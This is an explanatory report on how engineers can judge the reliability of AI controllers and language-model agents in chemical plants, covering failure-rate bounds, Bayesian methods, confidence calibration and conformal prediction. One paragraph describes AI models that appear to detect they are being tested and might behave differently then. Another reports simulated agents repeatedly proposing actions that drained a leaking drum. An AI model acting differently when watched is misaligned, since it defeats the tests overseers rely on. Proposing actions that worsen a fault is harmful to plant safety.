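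The Liaison Council asks developers to reduce the rate of missed faults "as much as possible" but sets no percentage, because the past data are so limited. If the records hold only six faults, detecting all six is weak evidence that the AI rarely misses one, since a detector that misses one fault in five would also catch all six about 26% of the time. Simulated faults allow more tests, but engineers can only simulate the faults they have thought of.

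Controllers have a similar problem because operators work to keep the plant away from dangerous conditions, so their records contain little about how to get out of them. ENEOS and Preferred Networks require their AI, which acts directly on the plant, to report when conditions are outside its training range.

### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent reads alarms and measurements as text and writes commands or new setpoints. Its output can vary between runs even when the readings are identical. If an agent recovers from a fault in 80% of attempts, it would usually pass a single test, but ten runs would expose at least one failure about 89% of the time. Engineers therefore have to run each scenario repeatedly, and repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model.

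*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on 20 fault scenarios in a simulated reactor and distillation column. With no agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With agents, 5 to 15 did, depending on the model and how the system checked its proposals. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without checks. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure cut that to 7, while review by a second call to the same model raised it to 15. For Mistral 7B, none of the checks changed the total of 7.

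Some agents did harm. In one scenario, liquid was leaking from a drum, and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at minute 23 of the run instead of minute 46. In further trials on selected failures, agents kept proposing actions that would drain the drum even when they had the relevant information.

The fall from 18 stops to 5 is less impressive than it looks, because the 18 stops occurred in a plant where nobody responded to the faults. A human operator would presumably have started some of the standby pumps too. Vyas and Mercangöz also ran each combination only once, and the simulator they used to check proposals exactly matched the simulated plant.

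They also paused the process while the agents worked. With that simulator check, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds, or nearly 7 minutes, per decision. When the reflux pump, which returns liquid to the top of the column, failed, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later. If the process had kept running, the agent would probably have acted too late. A hardware-in-the-loop test would reveal this kind of delay.

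Performance on simpler tasks is also uneven. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), language models tuned controllers for simulated processes with delays, succeeding on 75% to 89% of 100 first-order processes and 77% to 79% of 100 second-order ones. According to the paper, these results do not establish readiness for use in a plant, because engineers still have to test for noise, valve limits and errors in the process model.

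Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, used a real plant in South Korea that dries air for industrial dry rooms. They first gave agents nine tasks replayed from the plant's records, including four real incidents. Agents avoided the most tempting mistake about 20 percentage points more often when given a detailed description of the plant. Engineers are therefore testing the description as well as the model, and a later edit to it could change the agent's behaviour as much as a new model would.

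The agents then changed setpoints on the live plant. A fixed safety layer checked every command against permitted ranges, step sizes and waiting times, and refused changes if a person had recently intervened. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. With so few runs, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 98%, but the runs do include the plant's response to the agents' own commands.

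The AI company Anthropic has also reported that, during safety evaluations, some of its Claude models produced text suggesting that they were being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, engineers will find it harder to predict what it will do in use. An agent in a plant simulator could detect such signs too, such as a pump that fails at the same minute every morning. Shadow running uses real data, but the agent could still detect that a valve doesn't move when ordered to. A live trial within tight limits removes that clue because the agent's orders do move the valve.

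## How much does a record of trouble-free running prove?

An AI that has controlled a real plant for months has passed a test that no simulator can offer. Control Global gives two such records for the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, one covering the first 35 days (840 hours) in closed loop and the other covering more than four years of routine use. Both are clean, but an AI could produce either one and still fail more often than a plant owner would accept.

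### The zero-failure bound

Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of $r$ per hour. Divide $T$ hours into $n$ short intervals. Each interval has a failure probability of about $rT/n$, so the probability that all of them pass without a failure is $(1 - rT/n)^n$. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

$$P(\text{no failures in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-rT}$$

An AI that fails once every 280 hours on average has a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of running for 840 hours without a failure. For a less reliable AI, the probability is lower. An engineer who sees 840 hours without a failure can therefore reject failure rates above one in 280 hours.

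The general rule comes from setting $e^{-rT}$ equal to 0.05, which gives $rT = \ln 20 \approx 3$. With 95% confidence,

$$r < \frac{3}{T}$$

For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3.

The 840 hours are thus consistent with up to about 31 failures a year. Four full years, or 35,040 hours, are consistent with up to about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. The column's actual running time was somewhat shorter because the plant shut down for maintenance. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, so the AI may be far more reliable, but a much longer record would be needed to show it.

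*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the AI meets the bound. That chance also depends on what engineers knew about the AI before the run.

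The bound also applies only to the events that were counted, which during the 840 hours were takeovers and off-specification product. If a plant owner also counted every time the level strayed beyond the 2% that the Yokkaichi team hopes for, the record would probably not be clean. A single failure does not necessarily ruin a long record, because one failure in $T$ hours raises the upper limit from $3/T$ to about $4.7/T$.

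### Safety integrity levels

The safety integrity levels behind the Japanese guideline come from IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, and are much stricter. For a function that operates continuously, each level is a band of dangerous failures per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate how many failure-free hours would show that a system is below the upper edge of each band:

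| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free time, 95% confidence | Failure-free time, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours (340 years) | 4.6 million hours (530 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million hours (34,000 years) | 460 million hours (53,000 years) |

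Demonstrating even the weakest level would take 34 years on one column, which is too long to wait before deciding whether to hand over control. Protections that act only when needed are easier to test, because their levels limit the chance of failing on each demand. Ladkin and Littlewood give 300 successful demands as the number needed to show a failure probability below one in 100. Engineers can trigger an interlock that many times in a workshop.

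An optimising controller behind interlocks does not need to meet any of these levels. Its job is to save steam and keep the product on specification, and the interlocks are there to prevent harm when the controller fails. Under guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a plant owner may not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ failures an hour for an ordinary control system. If the safety case relies on a lower rate, the control system becomes a safety-related system and must meet all the obligations that apply to one.

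The four-year record at Yokkaichi is more useful when combined with the interlock's failure rate. Suppose the AI fails 0.75 times a year, the highest rate consistent with the record, and every failure pushes the column to its interlock's limit. If the interlock fails on one demand in 100, harm would follow about 0.0075 times a year, or once in 130 years. This calculation is valid only if the AI and the interlock fail independently. A shared level sensor that sticks at 50% would give the AI a false reading and disable the interlock at the same time. The AI's failure rate still matters, because halving it halves the demands on the interlock. HSE's *Functional safety* notes that designers normally build process control systems to maximise production rather than prevent accidents, but that failures of these systems often lead to accidents.

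### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

The case against relying on running time alone is more than thirty years old. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further $t$ hours is

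$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If the period ahead, $t$, is as long as the clean record so far, $t_0$, the probability that it will also be clean is one half. After 35 clean days, for example, the observer should give the AI an even chance of another 35. After four clean years, the chance of one more clean year is 80%, and the chance of ten more is 29%. An observer needs a record of a billion clean hours before giving even odds of another billion.

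An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the system needs a shorter trouble-free run to trust it, but that opinion has to be very strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the target is even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing, and the test can last only a thousand. The observer must already believe the odds are close to even before the test begins, because the test adds very little.

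Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem either, because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

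Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run, on average, for 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing once.

Mechanical engineers can sometimes avoid a long trial by overloading a part. If a beam holds twice its intended load, it will almost certainly hold the intended load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. A controller that handles a very high feed flow may still fail at a moderate one if a sensor drops out during a pump change.

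According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating level 4 systems, while another part notes that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to avoid the problem by designing the surrounding system so that nobody needs complex software to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good they believed it to be. Any further protection had to come from separate equipment.

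### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually have other evidence besides running time, such as simulator tests, hazard studies and experience with the interlocks, and they can use Bayesian statistics to combine it with the operating hours. They describe their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it as the hours accumulate. If there have been no failures, however, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify the whole distribution.

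Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues developed, requires much less. An engineer might state only, "I am 90% confident that this AI fails no more than once in ten years." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable result. After a clean run, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one failure in ten years. It puts the other 10% at the rate the engineer hopes to rule out, because an AI that only just misses the requirement is the hardest kind of inadequate AI to detect.

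Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence, $\varepsilon$ the rate it refers to, and $p$ the higher rate that the engineer wants to rule out. After $T$ clean hours, the confidence that the true rate is below $p$ is at least

$$C = \frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pT}}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the ordinary bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million, because the calculation then assumes that the car is probably inadequate.

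The required running times are more manageable for an optimising controller. Suppose a plant owner wants 95% confidence that the AI fails less than once a year. Under the ordinary bound, this takes three years without a failure. If the engineers start out 90% confident that the AI fails no more than once in ten years, the formula gives ten months. If they start out 50% confident, it gives 3.3 years, and at 10% it gives 5.7 years.

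Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior, and somebody has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. On a column, this supports confidence that the AI and its interlock together will prevent harm, but not 90% confidence that the learned model will hold the level steady. The method also cannot support any claim better than $\varepsilon$, however long the AI runs. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't really refute Littlewood and Strigini, since extreme claims still need extreme prior beliefs, but it makes modest claims easier to support and shows which prior belief they depend on.

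### More sites, faster tests and near misses

A plant owner with ten identical columns can collect operating hours ten times as fast. Four failure-free years on all ten would give 350,400 hours and a bound of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, just inside level 1. Pooling helps less when the required failure rate is very low. In Butler and Finelli's aircraft example, testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

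Running hours from different copies can be added together only if the copies run the same model in similar conditions. Yokkaichi and Fadhili use the same learning algorithm, but their engineers trained separate models on separate simulators, so their hours should not be combined.

Success at other sites is some evidence that a method will work at a new one. If the method has worked at all $n$ sites that tried it, and an observer began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success at the next site at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Five successes out of five give 86%. This assumes that each site had the same chance of success and that failed trials would have been counted. The second assumption is doubtful when the companies choose what to announce.

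A simulator can also shorten testing when an AI makes decisions infrequently. An AI that moves a valve every 15 minutes makes about 1.2 million decisions in 34 years, and a simulator that ran ten a second would finish them in about 33 hours. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers could in theory show very high reliability for a slow system this way. But they warn that slower systems usually need more computing time per decision, and that checking whether each answer is correct can take longer than producing it. The simulator also has errors of its own, so strong evidence about how the AI performs in the simulator is weaker evidence about how it will perform on the column.

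Near misses are more common than failures, but counting them tightens the bound on the failure rate only if engineers know from some other source how often a near miss turns into a failure. Suppose that 40 times in a year the level strays beyond 57% and recovers, with no failures. The engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 40 near misses would become failures in the long run. At 40 near misses a year, that allows up to about three failures a year, which is the same bound they would get from one clean year without counting near misses.

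Near misses are more useful for finding faults than for proving reliability. Each one gives engineers a recording of the AI in difficulty, so they can correct the cause before it does damage.

### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and declare that their software meets a given level, but that this usually doesn't work. For it to work, the inputs must have the same distribution as before, the failure rate must be constant, and the log must include every failure. Engineers also have to rule out hidden influences. In one case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.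 A log from a site with good reception would not have shown the problem.

Running time should be counted separately for each operating condition, and on a column a new feedstock is an obvious change in conditions. Suppose a trouble-free four-year record includes 100 hours with feed from a particular supplier. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75 failures a year for the whole period, but 3/100 an hour, or one failure in 33 hours, for that supplier's feed. If the plant owner then switches entirely to that supplier, the second bound is the relevant one, unless engineers have good reason to think that the feeds behave alike.

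A trouble-free record may leave out some conditions altogether. If operators always switch to manual control before a storm, the AI's record contains no storms, and it can look excellent for years because the AI has run only in easy conditions. The Yokkaichi record is better in this respect because it covers every season and daily changes in the feed.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical, not just similar. Taken literally, this would make almost any plant's history worthless, because no two winters are the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give a record partial credit instead of reusing or discarding all of it. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean record from autumn and winter must now operate in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 9% of those in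 the new season, compared with 14% in the old one, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be at least as safe as before. Even so, 1,000 clean situations from the old season replace only about 120 from the new one.

More winter driving doesn't help much, because it can't show whether summer is any worse. With 200 trouble-free summer situations, adding 1,000 from winter raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to about 90%. Exactly how much a winter situation counts relative to a summer one depends on the assumptions, and the ratio would differ for a column. But if a record from an easier season on the same roads counts for only about an eighth as much, a plant owner should expect a record to count for much less when the feedstock is unfamiliar.

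### After a model update

Retraining produces a new model, and the old record contains no hours of that model in operation. Engineers usually retrain a model to improve it, and on average they may succeed, but Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Zhao and colleagues explain that a trend of improvement over earlier versions offers little reassurance, because a forecast based on it won't reflect a bad update until the new version fails.

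How much of the record survives depends on how sure engineers are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for a car whose old version had covered 69 million miles without a fatality. Their formula also applies to the controller that needed ten clean months to show fewer than one failure a year:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra clean miles for the car | Extra clean running for the controller |
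|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 3 months |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 2 years and 2 months |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs far more running than the old one did, because engineers start with a weaker belief about it. They began with 90% confidence that the old version met a demanding goal, but they believe only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If they can justify the original 90% for the new version by repeating the tests that supported it, they can assess it from scratch and need only ten months of running.

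A very long clean record can even count against the update. The longer the old version runs without failing, the more plausible it becomes that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is worse.

Plant owners therefore need to know when the model changed, which is not always obvious. If the vendor of a language-model agent updates the underlying model, the record starts again even though nobody at the plant has changed anything. If the Yokkaichi model changed in April 2022, according to one of Yokogawa's accounts, the 840 hours were run by the earlier model and cannot simply be added to the later years.

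One sensible response is to give a new version less to do at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on introducing self-driving cars in stages. The early stages limit exposure while confidence is low, and each trouble-free stage supports a prediction about the next. Operators could likewise start a retrained controller with narrow valve limits and restore the old ones as it builds a clean record.

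### Failures that never reach the log

A log may be clean because nobody noticed the failures. If the plant detects only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so four clean years are consistent with up to 1.5 failures a year instead of 0.75. Poor optimisation is especially easy to miss because a slightly higher energy bill triggers no alarm. The learned controller in Darmstadt ran stably but cost more than the rules it replaced.

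Operators who do their jobs well can hide an AI's failures. HSE gives one in ten as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the right action when needed. Suppose the column's operators correct nine of every ten serious AI mistakes in time to prevent off-specification product or a shutdown, and the plant owner counts only those two outcomes. An AI that makes 7.5 serious mistakes a year would then appear to make 0.75. The record fairly describes the AI and the operators together, but it greatly overstates how well the AI would do without them.

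Counting takeovers helps, as long as someone also records the reasons for them. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in companies' published reports of human drivers taking over from self-driving cars. Some drivers intervene because they are uneasy, even though the car would have driven safely. At other times, neither the driver nor the car detects the danger, and luck prevents an accident. If managers treat fewer takeovers as a sign of success, they give people a reason not to intervene.

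It is hard to tell afterwards whether a takeover was necessary. Suppose an operator takes control when the level reaches 58%, and the level then returns to 50%. The operator's action worked, but the AI might have brought the level back too. Salako and Muhammad explain that investigators have to use the readings from before the takeover to work out what would have happened without it, and that the answer depends on the model they use.

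Missing detail in a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to allow for it. An entry such as "AI off, 14:10" could mean that someone switched the AI off because it was draining the column, or because a technician wanted to calibrate a sensor. The four-year record that Control Global gives for Yokkaichi also leaves out how often the operators stepped in.

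## Can the AI's own confidence be used to decide when it should act?

An operating record gives one failure rate for a whole period, but the AI's next valve move may be much safer or riskier than average. Many models attach a confidence figure to each output. If that figure is accurate, the AI can make the moves it will probably get right and leave the rest to the operator.

### Where the figure comes from

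A model that chooses among several options usually gives option $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a model gives opening the steam valve a score of 2, leaving it alone a 1 and closing it a 0, these scores convert to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities add up to 100% even if a broken sensor is sending the model nonsense, so a high probability shows only that one option scored well above the others.

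Engineers can also train several models on the same records, from different random starting points, and see how far their forecasts differ. If five models' forecasts for the level in 15 minutes all fall between 51% and 53%, the forecast looks reliable. If they range from 46% to 58%, most of them must be wrong. Models trained on the same records can share a mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than disagreement is that it's wrong.

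A model can give its forecast with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus $1.96\sigma$.

A model can be uncertain because its data is noisy or because the conditions are unfamiliar. A gauge that fluctuates by a point either way adds a little uncertainty to every forecast, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) recommends measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately, because a fault diagnosis can be reliable despite noise but not when the conditions are new to the model.

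### Measuring calibration

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose the column's AI makes 1,000 moves in a supervised trial, and engineers count a move as right if the level stays between 45% and 55% for the next 15 minutes.

| Stated confidence | Moves | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 528 | 88% | 7 points |
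| 80% | 300 | 231 | 77% | 3 points |
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 2 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of moves in each row:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 5.3 \text{ points}$$

That may sound tolerable, but the top row should have contained 30 mistakes and contained 72.

A low ECE doesn't make the confidence figures useful either. If the AI attached 82% to every move, its ECE would be almost zero, because 82.1% of the moves were right, but operators couldn't use the figure to tell right moves from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the figures separate right moves from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right move and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The AI in the table scores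 0.143, only slightly better than the 0.147 it would score by stating 82% for every move.

### Acting above a cut-off

The simplest way to use confidence is to let the AI act above a cut-off and pass everything else to the operator. With the same 1,000 moves, the results would be:

| AI acts at or above | Moves it makes | Errors among them | Moves left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 17.9% | 0 |
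| 80% | 900 | 15.7% | 100 |
| 95% | 600 | 12.0% | 400 |

A higher cut-off lowers the AI's error rate but gives the operator more to do. At the 95% cut-off, the AI would refer about 38 decisions a day to the operator for a column that needs a move every 15 minutes, probably in clusters when the weather or feed was changing. The best cut-off depends on what a mistake costs compared with the operator's time. Google's cooling system spares operators some of this work because its AI drops low-confidence actions and chooses from the rest.

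Deferring to a person also assumes that the person will do better. The AI was right on 73% of the 400 moves below the 95% cut-off. If the operator gets 90% of them right, total mistakes fall from 179 to 112. If the operator gets only 70% right, the total rises to 192.

Engineers can recalibrate the AI by treating its "95%" as 88%. This makes the figure accurate but doesn't change how the AI ranks its moves. A plant owner who can accept an error rate of at most 5% would find no suitable cut-off in this table, and would need a model that better separates good moves from bad ones.

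### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which works like this for a forecast of the column's level:

1. Engineers train the model on some of the records and keep 99 other cases for calibration.
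2. They run the model on those 99 cases and note how far each forecast was from the measured level.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick number $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $\alpha$ is the share of misses they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and 5% misses, $k$ is 95.
4. If the 95th error is 2.4 points, they put 2.4 points on either side of every new forecast. A forecast of 52% becomes an interval from 49.6% to 54.4%.

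The new level then has at least a 95% chance of falling inside the interval. This holds for any model, but a poor model gets wide intervals. The AI could act only when the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%, and defer otherwise.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95.

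Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies to all forecasts on average, so the AI may do worse on the forecasts it selects for action. Higher confidence also requires more data. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999.

### Why a fault or new feedstock breaks the guarantee

*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as a formal version of a stable, in-control process. A fault or a change of feedstock ends that stability. Suppose a new feed boils differently and the model's errors double. The interval is still 2.4 points either way, because the engineers calculated it from the old feed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval now contains the true level about 67% of the time instead of 95%, or about 49% if the errors triple.

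Operators hardly need the AI's confidence intervals in normal operation, when nearly every move is safe. They need them most during a fault, when a bad move can do the most damage, but the AI may keep acting then because its intervals look as narrow as before.

### Tests under changed conditions

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. Some test cases came from the same conditions as the training data, and others from the same range of conditions in different proportions (a moderate shift). In the severe shifts, the training data contained little or nothing like the test conditions. These shifts included a power plant in hotter weather than any in the training data, jet engines with a new kind of fault, and an air-quality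 sensor in its first winter.

The table gives the average share of true values that fell inside the intervals for four of the methods:

| Method | Familiar conditions | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Gaussian process, whose intervals widen away from its data | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Conformal prediction | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, when it gave an interval | 96% | 95% | 88% |

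Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, the average under severe shift ranged from 40% to 75%. Fine-tuning the models on the original data did not reliably help.

The methods failed in different ways. Models built from decision trees repeat the last value they learned once an input goes beyond its training range. For buildings with more glass than any in the training data, two of these models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 units when the true average was 25.4, and tree-based intervals contained the true value only 2% to 4% of the time. With one setting, a Gaussian process's intervals contained every true value for a ship's turbine, but they were twice as wide as the full range of possible values. The ensemble's intervals were too narrow but tended to be wider where its errors were larger. A cut-off based on ensemble disagreement might therefore catch many of the riskier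 moves, even when the stated 95% coverage is wrong.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and gives no usable interval when too few do. This happened in 85% of the severe cases, and in 95% for the power plant in hot weather. Withholding an interval is sensible when the model has so few similar cases to draw on, but an AI that deferred to the operators whenever it had no usable interval would hand them nearly every decision when a heatwave began.

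Of these cases, the air-quality sensor is the closest to an ordinary plant instrument. No more than 1.6% of its later readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input, so a range check would have passed almost all of them. But the cold and the sensor's age had changed how the readings related to the true value. In one training run, the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value in only 69% to 74% of hours each month from December to March, and the conformal intervals in 86% to 93%. On held-out data from before December, both had contained it in at least 93% of hours. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) also reports substantial shortfalls in coverage on air-quality data when intervals calibrated in spring were used in autumn, or when the year changed.

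Lawal and colleagues chose severe shifts, and only the air-quality data came from a long field deployment, so their averages don't predict how often a particular plant's intervals will fail. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a new method, whose confidence fell clearly on six datasets, including one from a power plant, after researchers added random noise to the inputs. But heavy noise is easier to detect than a fouled heat exchanger, because fouling can leave every reading within its normal range.

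Engineers can also favour recent calibration cases. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), this keeps coverage approximately right under gradual drift, though coverage may fall short by an amount that depends on the size of the drift. The approach suits slow fouling better than a sudden change of feedstock, when there are no cases from the new feedstock yet.

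Calibration data, like test data, should come from whole stretches of running rather than scattered readings. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on random readings from the same jet engines they had trained on, one conformal method's coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%.

### Language models' stated confidence

A language model can state its confidence in its answer, such as "95% sure the reflux pump has failed". Engineers can also calculate a confidence figure from the probabilities the model gives each possible next piece of text. The stated figure is usually less accurate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16 to 27 points for stated confidence across four models, compared with 3 to 11 points for recalibrated probabilities.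 Stated confidence still carried some information that the probabilities did not.

Models differ greatly in how useful their stated confidence is. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about a set of financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and had tools for searching the files. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, so a 90% cut-off would not have deferred any of them. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of its answers were right.

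With irrelevant documents added, the same cut-off would have reduced GPT-5.6-sol's error rate only from 21% to 19%. For Anthropic's Fable 5, it would have reduced errors from 19% to 11% among answers with a usable confidence figure, but it would also have deferred 31% of those answers. A cut-off that helps with one model can therefore be nearly useless with another. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the true error rates are probably lower.

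Newer or more accurate models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, although two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age and found that stated confidence was uninformative or misleading for five of them. The paper cites work that traces overconfidence to training that rewards models for preferred answers.

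Small models, which a plant can run on its own computers, tend to be overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *OperAItor*'s simulated plant used two models of about that size. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) adds that overconfidence was strongest where the models' internal probabilities showed real uncertainty, which is where a confidence cut-off should stop the AI from acting.

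### Guessing, and what a quiz cannot show

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Its quiz covers more than 40 topics. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

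Suppose operators ask an agent 100 questions about the plant that it can't answer correctly, such as the highest safe temperature for a particular pump. At those rates, one model would give 59 wrong answers and the other would give 4. The real numbers could be quite different, because the rate depends on the questions. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported 15% for the same Google model before Artificial Analysis revised the quiz. The rate also changes quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate on the earlier version of the quiz fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

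An agent with access to the plant's manuals has less need to guess, but the models in Sánchez's test gave confident wrong answers even though they could search the documents. Sánchez therefore recommends that an agent link each statement to evidence that someone else can check. In a control room, that could be the sensor's name, the time of the reading and the page of the procedure, which an operator can look up, unlike the basis for a figure such as "98% sure". If a plant owner also wants a confidence cut-off, engineers should set it from the agent's results on that plant's own questions.

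A factual quiz is weak evidence of how well a model controls equipment. Despite its high guessing rate, GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Artificial Analysis' early robotics test, with 79 points to 75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Knowing when to decline a question is a different skill from choosing an action, seeing its effect and correcting it in time. The quiz also has no penalty for declining, but leaving a valve alone while the level in a column rises has consequences.

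*FactoryBench* (2026) is closer to plant work. It uses sensor recordings from two industrial robot arms during normal and faulty runs, including matched pairs of the same task with and without a fault. A model's confidence on these cases would be more relevant to a control room than its confidence about general facts, but the recordings, like a plant's old logs, don't change in response to the model's actions.

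## Does operators' trust follow a system's reliability?

During a shift, operators judge an AI by what they notice in the control room, such as a level that wanders or a valve that moves for no obvious reason. They can't see its long-run failure rate or check whether its "95% sure" is right 95% of the time. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how the behavior people observe affects their trust in automation, mostly with students running simulated plants. Trust falls when automation fails, but a fault that people can see may reduce trust more than one that spoils more product.

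### A simulated milk plant

The best-known experiments used a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Muir and Moray (1996) reported two of them in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulated plant at the University of Tsukuba in Japan to repeat the work.

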